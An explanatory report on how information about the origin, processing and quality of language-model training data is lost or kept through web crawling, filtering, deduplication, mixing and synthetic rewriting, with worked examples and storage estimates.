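# Preserving training data quality information through aggregation and synthetic generation

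## Quality information and the path training data takes

Training data quality information is what people know about where each text used to train an AI model came from, who wrote it, on what terms others may use it, and how reliable or useful it is. Large language models learn by predicting text, and developers train them on trillions of words, mostly from the web. That is more than anyone can read, so programs collect, clean, sort, combine and increasingly rewrite the text. At each step, the information about a document can be kept or lost.

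### One page on its way to a model

A tutorial by Common Crawl (2024), a non-profit that copies much of the public web and gives the copies away, follows one page through the organisation's files. The page is the Aragonese-language Wikipedia entry on Escopete, a village in central Spain. A crawler (a program that fetches web pages) copied it on 18 May 2024, shortly before 02:00 UTC. The index of that crawl has about 2.7 billion entries.

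For each visit, the archive keeps the request, the server's reply, the page's HTML and some metadata about the reply. Merity (2014), in *Navigating the WARC file format*, shows such a record for a radio station's page. The record gives the fetch time, the page and server addresses, the headers the server sent and a checksum (a short code computed from the content, which changes if the content does). It has no field for the author, licence or date of writing. If a page states these, they are somewhere in its HTML.

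Next, a parser extracts the readable text from the HTML. Common Crawl also publishes files of already extracted text, which contain only the body text of each page, and puts the server's headers and the page's links in separate metadata files.

Developers filter the text with simple rules and with classifiers, small models that label or score each document. What happens to the Escopete page depends on the pipeline. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps only English web text, so it would discard the page. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes a separate branch for other languages, with its own versions of the filters.

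Deduplication finds exact copies by their identical checksums and near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of words, then keeps one document from each matching group. Many sites republish Wikipedia, so the document it keeps may have a mirror site's address instead of Wikipedia's.

Mixing sets how much of each kind of text the model trains on. Beam's developers allotted 5 percent of the training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to web pages in languages other than English. That came to an average of 0.71 passes through this part of the collection, so the model was never trained on some of its text.

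Many developers also have a model rewrite documents. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had models turn web pages into tutorials, FAQs, tables and mathematical word problems. For example, a model could turn a village's population figures into a subtraction exercise. The original page is the seed, the rewriting model is the generator, and the exercise is synthetic data.

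For training, software joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into equal pieces, each 16,384 tokens long for Beam. The training program runs the pieces through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to predict each next token a little better. The finished parameters contain no link back to Escopete.

The order of the steps varies. Beam's pipeline removes exact copies before it filters anything, and Olmo 3's filters first.

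### Provenance, lineage and quality signals

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, distinguishes provenance from lineage, which people often treat as synonyms. Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who made it and on what terms. Lineage is the record of how it has changed since. For the Escopete page, provenance covers the address, the volunteer editors, Wikipedia's licence and the date of the crawl. Lineage covers the edits made before the crawl and every parser, filter and rewriting model applied after it.

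The difference matters when something goes wrong. If a parser scrambles a table, the document's address is still correct, and only a lineage record shows which program caused the error. But even a flawless processing log can't show where a file from an unnamed supplier originated. Datasets also have lineages, because developers build them from older datasets. The LaTeX papers in *Olmo 3* come from Proof-Pile-2, whose developers took them from an earlier dataset, RedPajama.

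A quality signal is any measurement or label that bears on a document's reliability, usefulness or risk. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a web collection that has such signals on every document, so that users can apply their own criteria. Some signals come from the text, like a word count or a classifier's score, and others come from the document's surroundings. For example, when Beam's pipeline finds identical code files in several repositories, it gives priority to the copy from the repository with more stars and forks, which are rough counts of how many programmers have bookmarked or copied the project.

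### Measuring the text, and what the text leaves out

Programs can compute a lot from text alone. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a web dataset of 24 trillion tokens, includes its filter rules as code. The pipeline rejects a document if it has fewer than 50 words, if a single word pair accounts for more than 20 percent of its characters, or if repeated ten-word runs account for more than half. It also rejects pages with a low score for English, unless they look like mathematics or code.

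A language model can also measure a text's fluency by its perplexity, a number that is low when the words are easy to predict. A filter can then drop texts with high perplexity. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that fluent nonsense passes such a filter. Their small models annotate 18 properties of a document, including information density, depth of reasoning and commercial bias.

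The 18 do not include the author, licence or date of writing. The models receive only the text, so they can judge how quickly its content will go stale but cannot determine when it was written.

Text alone doesn't establish whether anyone checked a claim before publishing it, or whether a person or a model wrote it. For example, a sentence that says a bridge opened in 1931 would be just as long and fluent if it said 1913. Determining which year is right requires evidence from outside the sentence, and knowing the right year still doesn't establish whether an editor checked it.

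Pages sometimes print a byline, a date or a licence notice, and a program can try to extract it. *CORTEX* (2026), describing another web-text pipeline, adds a second extraction program for this purpose because the first does not reliably pick up publication dates. Even a clean extraction yields only what the publisher chose to put on the page, and a site that copies the text can change the byline. Duplication poses a different problem, because a program can count copies only while they are still in the pool.

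"Quality" also has no fixed meaning. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of language models, lists finding a stable and general criterion for document quality among the core challenges of curating web text. Laguna's developers score several properties separately, remove text they are confident is noise, and sample the rest according to a combined score.

A tax office's guide to filing a 2011 return can be clear, correct for its year and full of worked examples. Such a guide is excellent practice in explaining a procedure step by step, but it would mislead someone filing this year because it presents superseded rates as confidently as the parts that still hold. A classifier for educational value would probably score it near the top. Idahl and colleagues note that documents with high educational scores can be outdated or commercially slanted, and that a legal analysis can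 score low and still be valuable for training. A developer who has kept the guide's date can use it to teach step-by-step explanation and exclude it as a source of current tax answers, but the score alone doesn't give them enough information to separate those uses.

### Records and summaries

A document-level record stores the provenance, lineage and quality signals of one document. A pool-level summary describes a whole dataset, for example with an average score or a list of source types.

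Beam has both a published summary and a detailed internal record of its training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that English web pages made up 35 percent of the training tokens and that training went through them 1.51 times on average. Inside Reflection, every stretch of tokens in the training file has a pointer to its source document, and a separate program checks the pointers and the mixture proportions before training starts. An engineer with the file can tell which pages the model trained on once and which twice, which an outsider can't learn from the summary. What else the engineer can learn depends on what Reflection stored with each source document. For example, the engineer can't use the pointer to look up a text's author if nobody stored that information.

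Records can be summarized, but they cannot be reconstructed from the summary. Suppose every document in one pool scores 3 out of 5, while a second pool is split evenly between documents that score 1 and documents that score 5. Both pools average 3, so a buyer who wants only documents that score 5 can't tell from the average that the second pool is worth paying for and the first is not.

### What processing cannot bring back

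Once a fact about a document's origin is gone from the text and from everything stored with it, processing that data cannot restore the fact. It has to be looked up in an outside record, such as the original crawl archive, or inferred, which gives only a guess.

Suppose a health ministry and a seller of food supplements publish the same paragraph, word for word. Once extraction has removed the addresses, the two documents are identical strings. Any program that uses only that string will produce the same output for both copies, or the same probability of each output if it is randomized, so its output cannot show which publisher the text came from. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) likewise describes information as disappearing when different messages converge on one message.

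Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let $X$ be the thing one wants to know about, $D$ the available data, and $Z$ anything computed from $D$ alone. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Li and colleagues use the inequality to explain why a model that trains repeatedly on its own output, with no outside check, cannot gain information about the task. It holds equally if $X$ is the publisher of a page, $D$ is the stripped text and $Z$ is a label that a program computes from it. An outside signal $S$ raises the ceiling to $I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$, and the second term is whatever $S$ adds about $X$ beyond the data already in hand. An archived copy of the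 page, with its address, is such a signal.

Inference works because text usually retains some traces of its origin. Spelling can suggest a country, and a mention of the 2020 Olympics being postponed rules out 2015 as the date of writing. A program can use these traces to make a good guess, but it needs outside knowledge to interpret them, typically from other documents with recorded origins. In their survey, Hohensinner and colleagues make a related distinction between methods for tracing a model's answers. Some methods preserve source information throughout, while others search for supporting sources afterward, which they consider only a simulation of tracing.

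The limit concerns facts about origin, not the overall value of synthetic data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes an apparent paradox. In classical information theory, deterministic processing adds essentially no information, yet synthetic data improves models and mathematicians derive new knowledge from old axioms. The paper resolves this by measuring information for an observer with limited computing power, who can gain from having implicit information made explicit. A generator may well make the Escopete page easier to learn from, but it cannot work out from the text who edited the page.

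### Who needs the information

A developer can choose a training mixture largely from signals in the text. In *Olmo 3*, classifiers sort web pages into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and the developers use these groups to decide what to leave out and what to repeat. If they lost the labels, they could run the classifiers again. A developer who cared only about test scores could discard all author and licence information and might never need it.

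The buyer of a dataset wants to know whether the licence permits the intended use, whether the documents overlap with ones the buyer already has, and whether a model wrote them. Reading a sample shows whether the prose is good but answers none of these questions. The seller may know the answers or, as can happen with pooled mortgages, may have bought the data from someone else who did.

Tracing a fault starts from the model's output and works back to the data. If a model keeps giving the wrong dose for a drug, an engineer wants to find the documents behind the error, then everything else from that source, then any other dataset that drew on it. Hohensinner and colleagues list tracing misinformation back to its flawed source as one use of provenance. A list of source types does not help, because it does not identify anything to remove. The need also tends to arise months after training, when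 it is too late to start keeping records.

An auditor checks whether the developer's statements about the data are true, for instance that it had the rights to the text or removed personal information. The auditor needs complete records and something to test them against, such as the archived crawl or a supplier's contract. The program that checks Beam's training file can confirm that the pointers are intact, but it belongs to Reflection and works on Reflection's records, so it doesn't give an auditor independent evidence.

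## Keeping quality information through scraping, filtering and mixing

Most of the information lost in turning a web page into a training file is easy to keep. A program that strips a page's address can first copy it into another column, and a filter that computes a score can save it. But different steps discard different information, so the pipeline has to add to the record as it processes the document.

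### Text extraction

An extractor has to discard menus, headers, sidebars and footers to isolate a page's main text, but many sites put the byline, date and licence notice there. An extractor that removes these parts more thoroughly can therefore lose more provenance. The page's URL is in the archive's crawl record but may not be in the HTML, so it is kept only if the pipeline copies it from that record.

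*CORTEX* compares its pipeline with those behind four widely used web datasets: C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC. None of the four extracts metadata such as the publication date from the page. CORTEX passes the date to a classifier that separates time-sensitive documents from the rest, then uses a different quality scorer for each group. This may let the pipeline treat an old tax guide differently from an old geometry lesson.

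Some files lose content before extraction. According to a notice on Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025), the organisation truncated large files at 1 MiB (about a million bytes) until March 2025 and has truncated them at 5 MiB since. The archive's records have a field for truncation. If a pipeline doesn't carry that field forward, a contract that was cut in half can be mistaken for a complete but badly drafted one.

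Extractors also damage text they keep, especially formulas and tables. Essential AI's documentation for its web dataset, *Essential-Web*, lists labels for leftover HTML, broken mathematical expressions and references to missing figures. A model assigns these labels by reading the extracted text, so it can miss a formula that was removed without leaving a visible gap.

A pointer to the archived original is a better safeguard, because it allows the text to be extracted again. *Essential-Web v1.0* recounts that the developers of FineMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages, re-extracted billions of pages with a program designed for mathematics. To allow this, a pipeline should store the identifier of the archive record, the crawl date, and the parser's name and version. If it also extracts an author, date and licence, it should save the exact wording, because "free to use" and "CC BY 4.0" are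 not the same permission.

### Filtering

Suppose a classifier gives each document one of six grades, all equally common, and a filter keeps grades four, five and six. A document's grade then carries $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The decision to keep or drop accounts for one bit. Three grades remain equally likely among the survivors, so they still differ by

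$$\log_2 6 - 1 = \log_2 3 = 1.58 \text{ bits.}$$

If the pipeline writes out only the surviving text, it loses all 1.58 bits, and a barely acceptable document looks the same as an excellent one. (These are bits about the grade. If the classifier is poor, they contain less about quality itself.)

Quality scores are still useful for documents that pass the filter, because those documents differ in quality. *Olmo 3* describes building a mix of 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. Including several copies of the top 5 percent and filling the rest of the mix with single copies of other documents gave better results than the obvious method of taking the best quarter of the pool once. Such a mix can't be built if the filter has discarded the scores.

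Quality tiers are a poor substitute for raw scores. In Olmo 3, a page's tier depends on how it ranks among other pages on the same topic, so adding a million better pages on that topic can drop it a tier. Its raw score doesn't change unless the classifier does, so the record should include the raw score and the classifier's version. Pipelines can easily store scores alongside tiers. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, describes a pipeline that gives every Indic document both a continuous score and a high, medium or low tier.

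That pipeline also has hard gates, which can reject a document regardless of its score. Unless the pipeline saves the reason for each rejection, a developer can't tell whether a missing document failed a gate or scored badly.

Recording why each document was filtered out takes little storage. Olmo 3's first filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. An eight-byte identifier and a one-byte reason code for each of the 214 billion rejected documents would take about 1.9 terabytes. Developers don't need to store the rejected text, because Common Crawl already does.

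Scoring the rejects in full would take far more compute, since pipelines run simple rules first so that fewer documents reach the compute-heavy classifiers. Labelling the 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web took about 90,000 GPU hours. At that rate, labelling all of Olmo 3's rejects would take more than 800,000 GPU hours. Labelling a random one in a thousand would take about 800 and still give the developers 214 million labelled rejects, plenty to find out what a filter gets wrong.

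### What filters wrongly remove

In the best-known check of this kind, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a 2019 dataset. C4's developers had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 deleted pages by content and found that only about 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law and politics.

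The deletions also affected some groups of writers more than others. The list removed 42 percent of documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32 percent of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, against about 6 percent for White-aligned English. Dialect classifiers make mistakes, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including many that were neither sexual nor offensive.

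Word lists are crude, and most developers now rely more on learned classifiers. *RedPajama* cites reports that these classifiers can also underrepresent minorities. Its developers filtered one Common Crawl snapshot in different ways, trained a 468-million-parameter model on each version, and tested the models on benchmark questions and on Paloma, a collection of text from many domains. On Paloma they measured perplexity (lower is better).

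| Training data | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on Paloma |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Near-copies removed, Gopher rules | 37.6 | 34.5 |
| Near-copies removed, C4 rules | 36.8 | 56.9 |

The Gopher rules, which test things like length and repetition, raised the benchmark average a little but made the model slightly worse at predicting the varied text in Paloma. C4's rules made its predictions much worse. A developer who looked only at the benchmark average would have considered both filters successful. RedPajama's developers suspect that Paloma's wide range of domains partly explains the worse predictions, which would mean that the filters removed kinds of writing the benchmarks don't test. The evidence is indirect, because the filtered versions also had near-copies removed and the models were small.

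RedPajama-V2, the dataset behind this experiment, stores the number of listed words in each document instead of deleting documents that contain them. Users can apply C4's rule, a looser one, or none. They can also read a sample of the documents a rule would reject, which is the only direct way to measure wrongful removal.

### Deduplication

Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies, then near-copies, then repeated passages, which cut their web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, then 9.8 billion, then 9.7 billion. On average, each remaining document represents four from the original pool, and the other three had their own URLs and crawl dates, and perhaps different bylines.

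Olmo 3's developers kept the copy with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. RedPajama-V2's developers worked backwards from the newest crawl, flagging older copies. Both rules can favour a mirror over the site it copied. They also pass over the earliest crawled copy, which is often the best evidence of a text's age because the text must have existed by the time it was crawled.

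Deduplication can remove authors' names. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset from the makers of Olmo, reports that deduplicating by web address removed 53.2 percent of documents, mostly repeat visits to the same page. Deduplicating by full text removed 14.9 percent of the remainder. A further pass removed 18.7 percent of paragraphs, and the developers give the example of a byline that appears under all articles by the same author. Bylines and licence notices in page footers are both repetitive, so a program that looks for repetition will find them.

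#### Copies as a quality signal

The number of copies of a document is some evidence of its quality. *Olmo 3* cites earlier research in which documents with more copies tended to be somewhat better. Its developers still flattened the counts so that they could use a classifier to decide what to repeat.

*K2-V2* (2025), another open model, gave a document a weight of 3 if it had 2 to 5 copies, 5 for 6 to 100, 8 for 101 to 1,000, and 10 for more than 1,000. It used a few broad levels because it treats duplication as only an indirect sign of quality, and it set the weights by judgement and small experiments. English web documents with more than one copy made up about 37 percent of the training mix, compared with 20 percent for those with a single copy.

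A developer can choose either method only if the counts still exist. They also need to know how the counts were made, because near-copy detection depends on its settings. Essential AI's pipeline uses a common method called MinHash, which reduces each document to a set of short codes, here 126 of them in 14 bands of 9. For two documents, let $s$ be the share of their distinct word runs that appears in both. Any one code matches with probability $s$, and the program flags the pair if all nine codes in at least one band match. The probability of that is

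$$1-(1-s^9)^{14}.$$

The chance of detecting a pair of near-copies is 99.9 percent for documents that are 90 percent alike, 87 percent at 80 percent alike, and only 44 percent at 70 percent. Different bands would give different counts for the same pool. Essential AI also looked for near-copies only within each of its 101 crawl snapshots, so near-copies from different snapshots can both remain.

#### False matches

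To find exact copies, RedPajama-V2's developers used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks whether a text has probably appeared before but doesn't record where. It sometimes flags a new text as a duplicate. The developers set this error rate at 1 percent and published the identifiers of flagged documents so users can decide what to do with them. A pipeline that deletes every match immediately will lose some unique documents, with no way to identify them afterward.

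For each document kept after deduplication, the record should list the identifiers of its copies, the first and last crawl dates, and the matching method and its settings. If the pipeline cuts passages out of a document, the record should also include where the cuts were. Otherwise someone comparing the training text with the original page can't tell deliberate cuts from extraction errors.

### Mixing

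Mixing can hide which source a problem came from, even though it doesn't change any document. For example, a developer might pool encyclopedia articles, forum answers and scanned leaflets when some documents in each source have a defect such as garbled text.

| Source | Documents | Defect rate | Defective documents | Share of all defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 54% |
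| Forum answers | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 | 11% |
| Leaflets | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 | 36% |
| Whole pool | 1,000,000 | 1.68% | 16,800 | |

The pool's defect rate is only 1.68 percent, but the leaflets, which are 1 percent of the documents, contain 36 percent of the defects. Reading a random sample is unlikely to reveal this, because 200 documents from the pool would include, on average, two leaflets and three or four defects, too few to show a pattern. If the documents have source labels, a reader can sample 200 leaflets instead and find about 120 of them garbled.

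Now suppose the leaflets are about medicine, and the developer wants a model that is good at medicine. They include the leaflets four times. If source $i$ has $n_i$ documents, a defect rate $d_i$ and $w_i$ passes, the defect rate in training is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i n_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i n_i}.$$

For the leaflets this gives 34,800 defects in 1,030,000 documents, or 3.4 percent, twice the original rate. Repeating the forum answers four times instead would give 1.75 percent, and repeating the articles would give 1.18 percent. All three mixes start from the same pool, so a developer can't predict a mix's defect rate from the pool's average.

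Real mixes shift the balance between sources at least this much. *Olmo 3* gives the size of each source in both the pool and the final mix, so readers can calculate the average number of passes over each source.

| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
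| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

Mathematical pages make up less than 0.4 percent of the pool but 2.6 percent of the mix. Nothing suggests that they are unusually faulty, but if they were, their faults would be more than six times as common in the mix as in the pool.

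An average of 0.55 passes describes hardly any actual web page. The developers allowed up to seven copies of the best pages. The final mix has 3.15 billion web documents from a pool of 9.67 billion, so they left out at least 6.5 billion. To keep this information, a pipeline should store each document's source identifier and number of passes, and measure defects by source before mixing.

Some mixing decisions also depend on labels from much earlier steps. The Indic model's training mix gives synthetic translations and rewrites less weight, and its highest-quality slice excludes them. This is possible only because synthetic documents are still labeled as such when the data is mixed.

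Measurements of a corpus need records too. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) includes a census of how much formatting markup various training corpora contain. The program that produced the original census saved no output for individual rows, and six rows had to be measured again in August 2026. According to the paper, such figures also depend on how the corpus is sampled, so a defect rate should come with its sampling rule.

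### Rules for combining records

When a pipeline turns two documents into one, it also has to combine their records. The right method depends on whether the documents were copies of the same text or parts of a new one.

| Field | Copies of the same text | Different texts merged into one |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Keep all | Keep all, with the passage each one covers |
| Crawl date | Keep the first and last | Keep one for each passage |
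| Licence | Keep each beside its address | Apply the strictest |
| Risk label | Keep each beside its address | Apply the highest |
| Quality score | Keep each, with the scorer's name | Score the new text and keep the old scores |

For copies, the general rule is union, which means keeping everything that any of the records contained. The temptation is to pick the most convenient entry, such as the most permissive licence. But a site that copied an article may have put an open licence on it without any right to do so. (Hosting sites get licences wrong as well.)

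Giving a merged text the strictest of its source licences works only when the licences can be ranked by strictness, and some can't. For example, one Creative Commons licence requires adaptations to carry the same licence, which permits commercial use, while another forbids commercial use. No single licence for a merged text satisfies both. It is safer to store each licence as a set of conditions, combine the sets, and flag any conditions that conflict.

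The "highest risk" rule suits labels such as "contains medical records", because one such passage is enough for the label to apply to the whole text. But it underestimates probabilities. If five passages each have an independent 10 percent chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.9^5$, or 41 percent, while the highest individual risk is only 10 percent.

Quality scores from different sources often can't be combined, because a 0.3 from one classifier may not mean the same thing as a 0.3 from another. Placeholder Labs, a small dataset publisher, merged 35.2 million academic documents from the Dolma 3 pool, the collection behind Olmo 3, with about 6 million from another collection. It left the common quality field empty and kept the original scores only as evidence specific to each source. The publisher also never deletes a document on a MinHash match alone.

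All this requires records at the right level of detail. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish six levels: the open web, datasets, documents, chunks, sentences and tokens. A record for a merged document as a whole can't show which licence applies to which passage.

### Provenance polynomials

Database researchers use provenance polynomials, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced in 2007, to write down compactly how a result depends on its inputs. *Provenance for Regular Path Queries* (Grahne and Thomo, 2020) credits the three researchers with showing that all major forms of provenance fit into one algebraic framework.

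Each input gets a symbol. Addition joins alternative origins, any one of which would be enough to produce the result, and multiplication joins inputs that are all needed together. The symbols follow the usual rules of arithmetic, without subtraction or division, and so form what mathematicians call a commutative semiring.

For example, a health ministry publishes a paragraph about vaccination ($m$), and a mirror site has an exact copy ($r$). A developer keeps one copy of the paragraph and joins it to a table from a statistics office ($s$). The provenance of the new document is

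$$(m+r)\cdot s = ms + rs.$$

Both ways of making the document need the table. A developer can now answer different questions by putting in different values and choosing what addition and multiplication stand for.

| Question | Values | Addition | Multiplication | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the document stay if the mirror withdraws its copy? | $m=1,\ r=0,\ s=1$ | or | and | 1 (yes) |
| Can it stay if the statistics office withdraws the table? | $m=1,\ r=1,\ s=0$ | or | and | 0 (no) |
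| In how many ways could the developer have made it? | $m=r=s=1$ | plus | times | 2 |
| How strict is its licence, from 0 (free) to 3 (no permission)? | $m=1,\ r=3,\ s=2$ | lower value | higher value | 2 |

The last row contains the "strictest licence" rule for merged texts. It also assumes that anyone can choose freely between the copies, which is correct only if the ministry had the right to grant its licence. Other values work in the same way. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (2022) mentions trust levels and the clearance someone needs to see a fact.

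A plain list of sources, $\{m, r, s\}$, isn't enough to answer the first two questions, because it doesn't show that the mirror is replaceable and the table is not. The list can always be derived from the polynomial, but not the reverse. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) gives the general result that, for the basic database operations, any calculation of this kind can start from the polynomial, so one stored record can be used to answer questions that nobody has thought of yet.

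Powers and coefficients also carry information. In an example from *PUG* (2018), a query about three-step routes that start and end at the same point has the provenance $p^3+2pqr$. One route uses the link $p$ three times, and two routes use $p$, $q$ and $r$ once each. Someone who only needs to know which combinations of links are sufficient can reduce this to $p+pqr$. Since $p$ is enough by itself, the expression reduces further to $p$. Each reduction shortens the record but makes some later questions impossible to answer from it.

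Totals and averages need an extension, because the plain polynomials don't capture them, as *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) shows with a sample query. For the pool of articles ($A$), forum answers ($F$) and leaflets ($L$), the idea amounts to leaving each source's symbol beside its numbers:

$$\text{defect rate}=\frac{9{,}000A+1{,}800F+6{,}000L}{900{,}000A+90{,}000F+10{,}000L}.$$

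The rate is 1.68 percent with every symbol set to 1. Setting $L$ to 4 raises it to 3.4 percent, and setting $L$ to 0, which removes the leaflets from the pool, lowers it to 1.09 percent. The six stored numbers are enough to calculate all three rates, while the average gives only the first.

The method fits some pipeline steps poorly. *Data Flow Control* (2026) notes that no polynomial is generally accepted for difference, recursion or windowing. Windowing covers calculations in which the result for one row depends on other rows, such as the ranking used by percentile filters. Keeping only the newest copy causes a similar problem, because a new crawl can displace a document that was in the dataset the day before. The practical solution for these steps is to store the cut-off and the exact version of the pool.

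Full polynomials also slow down database queries, which is a main concern of *Data Flow Control*. Most training documents don't need full polynomials, though. For an ordinary web page with three exact copies, the polynomial is just a sum of four symbols, equivalent to a list of identifiers. Products become useful when pipelines merge texts.

### What open corpora keep

In 2024, most open corpora came without the material their filters had rejected. *RedPajama* compares 13 of them, and only DCLM-Pool and RedPajama-V2 include the raw data. RedPajama-V2 has 113 billion documents in five languages. Its developers computed 46 quality measures for each document in the higher-quality part of the collection (about 50 trillion tokens) and also kept the rest.

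Filtered datasets of that period usually have some metadata, but according to *Essential-Web v1.0* it is often just the address and a handful of quality scores, which makes it nearly impossible to select documents by subject afterwards. Essential-Web, from 2025, adds labels for topic, page type, reasoning depth, technical correctness and more to every document. To test the labels, its developers used a simple filter on them to select 29 billion tokens of mathematics. A model trained on this selection solved 21.3 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 26.4 percent for a model trained on FineMath, which used a special extractor and classifier. Selecting by label took only a query instead of the weeks of work needed for a purpose-built pipeline.

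Essential-Web also keeps each page's address, crawl time, archive identifier and checksums, but it has no metadata fields for author, licence or publication date. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*'s entry in Amazon's registry of open data, the collection's open licence does not change the licences of the pages inside it, so users have to check separately whether a particular page is free to use.

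*Dolma 3 Pool*, a dataset card from the Allen Institute for AI, describes Dolma 3, the data behind Olmo 3, as it was before the developers repeated any documents. It links to the final mix, which is a separate download. The names of the web folders give the topic and quality tier. Rows from the pool also have fields for the address, crawl date, classifier scores, removed passages and number of exact copies. After deduplication, the training text no longer shows how many copies of a document there were, but the number is still available in these fields. The fields don't include the addresses of the removed copies.

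The pool contains only the web pages and PDFs. For code, mathematics, LaTeX papers and encyclopedias, the card refers users to four other datasets, each with its own format. Keeping the datasets separate preserves the original records better than a careless merge would, but users have to assemble the full set themselves and rely on the other datasets staying online.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) addresses the licence problem by including only text that is in the public domain or under open licences, 8 terabytes in total. Membership in such a collection is a coarse form of provenance that survives even when a document's individual record is lost. But many open licences require users to credit the author, and for that they need the author's name and the exact licence.

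Text can be labeled by someone other than its publisher. In October 2025, Common Crawl used a recipe from IBM to release quality and category labels for the web addresses in its crawls, along with summaries for whole websites. Anyone whose dataset has kept the addresses can add these labels without reprocessing the text. The quality label only records whether a page passes IBM's standard, so it has the same drawback as any pass-or-fail filter.

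| Collection | Kept with the documents | Missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2 | 46 quality measures, duplicate flags, low-ranked documents | Quality measures for the low-ranked documents |
| Essential-Web | Address, crawl record, quality measures, subject and error labels | Author, licence, publication date |
| Dolma 3 pool | Address, crawl date, scores, topic, number of exact copies | Addresses of removed copies |
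| Common Crawl's labels | Pass or fail, category, website summary | Graded score |

### What storage costs

Olmo 3's final web pool has 36.5 trillion bytes of text in 9.7 billion documents, or about 3,800 bytes per document. A fairly complete record of each document's quality information would add less than a tenth to its size. The sizes below are estimates for a compact format, before compression.

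| Part of the record | Bytes per document |
|---|---|
| Address | 80 |
| Archive identifier | 16 |
| First and last crawl dates | 8 |
| Author, publication date and licence, where found | 30 |
| 46 quality measures, two bytes each | 92 |
| 12 main and 12 secondary labels | 24 |
| Identifiers of four copies | 32 |
| Source, parser, filter version and number of passes | 12 |
| Total | 294 |

This comes to about 2.9 terabytes for the whole pool, which would cost around 70 dollars a month to store at an assumed price of 25 dollars per terabyte per month. Storing the full address of every removed copy would add roughly another 2.3 terabytes.

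A careless format can take up far more space. If a pipeline writes each score as text, with a long field name and twenty digits, each score takes about 45 bytes, and 48 scores take more than 2,000 bytes, over half the size of the document. Rounding helps, since few classifiers are accurate to even three digits. Storing each repeated combination of labels only once also helps. Essential-Web has 1.2 billion different combinations, so a four-byte number can identify each one.

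*Essential-Web v1.0* shows that keeping labels and metadata with each document is practical at full scale. Its published repository takes up 75.3 terabytes for 23.6 billion documents, or about 3,200 bytes per document, including the text, labels and metadata.

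## Keeping quality information through synthetic generation

A filtered document keeps most of its original wording, so someone who has lost its record can search for a distinctive sentence and may find the source. This rarely works for synthetic data, because a generator writes new sentences. The pipeline therefore has to save links to both the seed and the generator when it makes the document, since part of the content comes from each.

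### What comes from the seed and what from the generator

To rephrase a document, a developer gives all of it to the generator and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article. The facts, viewpoint and mistakes come mostly from the original document, while the wording, order and omissions come from the generator. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average web document had 1,243 tokens and the average rephrasing had 708. Some of the lost text was surely padding, but a reader can't tell from the rephrasing whether caveats or sources were lost too.

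Question-and-answer generation also starts from a whole seed document. The document supplies the facts, while the model selects which ones to use in questions and generates any reasoning needed to reach the answers. In the subtraction exercise about a village's population, the model subtracts figures taken from the document, and either the figures or the subtraction can be wrong.

Textbook-style generation uses only a topic, some keywords or an outline as its seed. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, took outlines from web pages and had a model write chapters of about 450 tokens, often with exercises. Nearly every fact in such a chapter comes from the generator's parameters, so the URL of the page that supplied the outline is poor evidence for the chapter's claims.

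Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The seed is only the question, so everything in the answer comes from the teacher, including its errors and habits.

| Type | From the seed | From the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Facts, viewpoint, errors | Wording, order, omissions |
| Questions and answers | Facts, figures, errors | Choice of questions, reasoning, calculations |
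| Textbook-style | Topic or outline | Nearly all facts, examples and errors |
| Distillation | The question | The whole answer |

The rows of the table can overlap. Some rewriting prompts encourage the model to improve a weak page with information it learned in training, so a "rephrased" page may contain facts missing from its seed. Readers need to see the prompt to tell which row applies.

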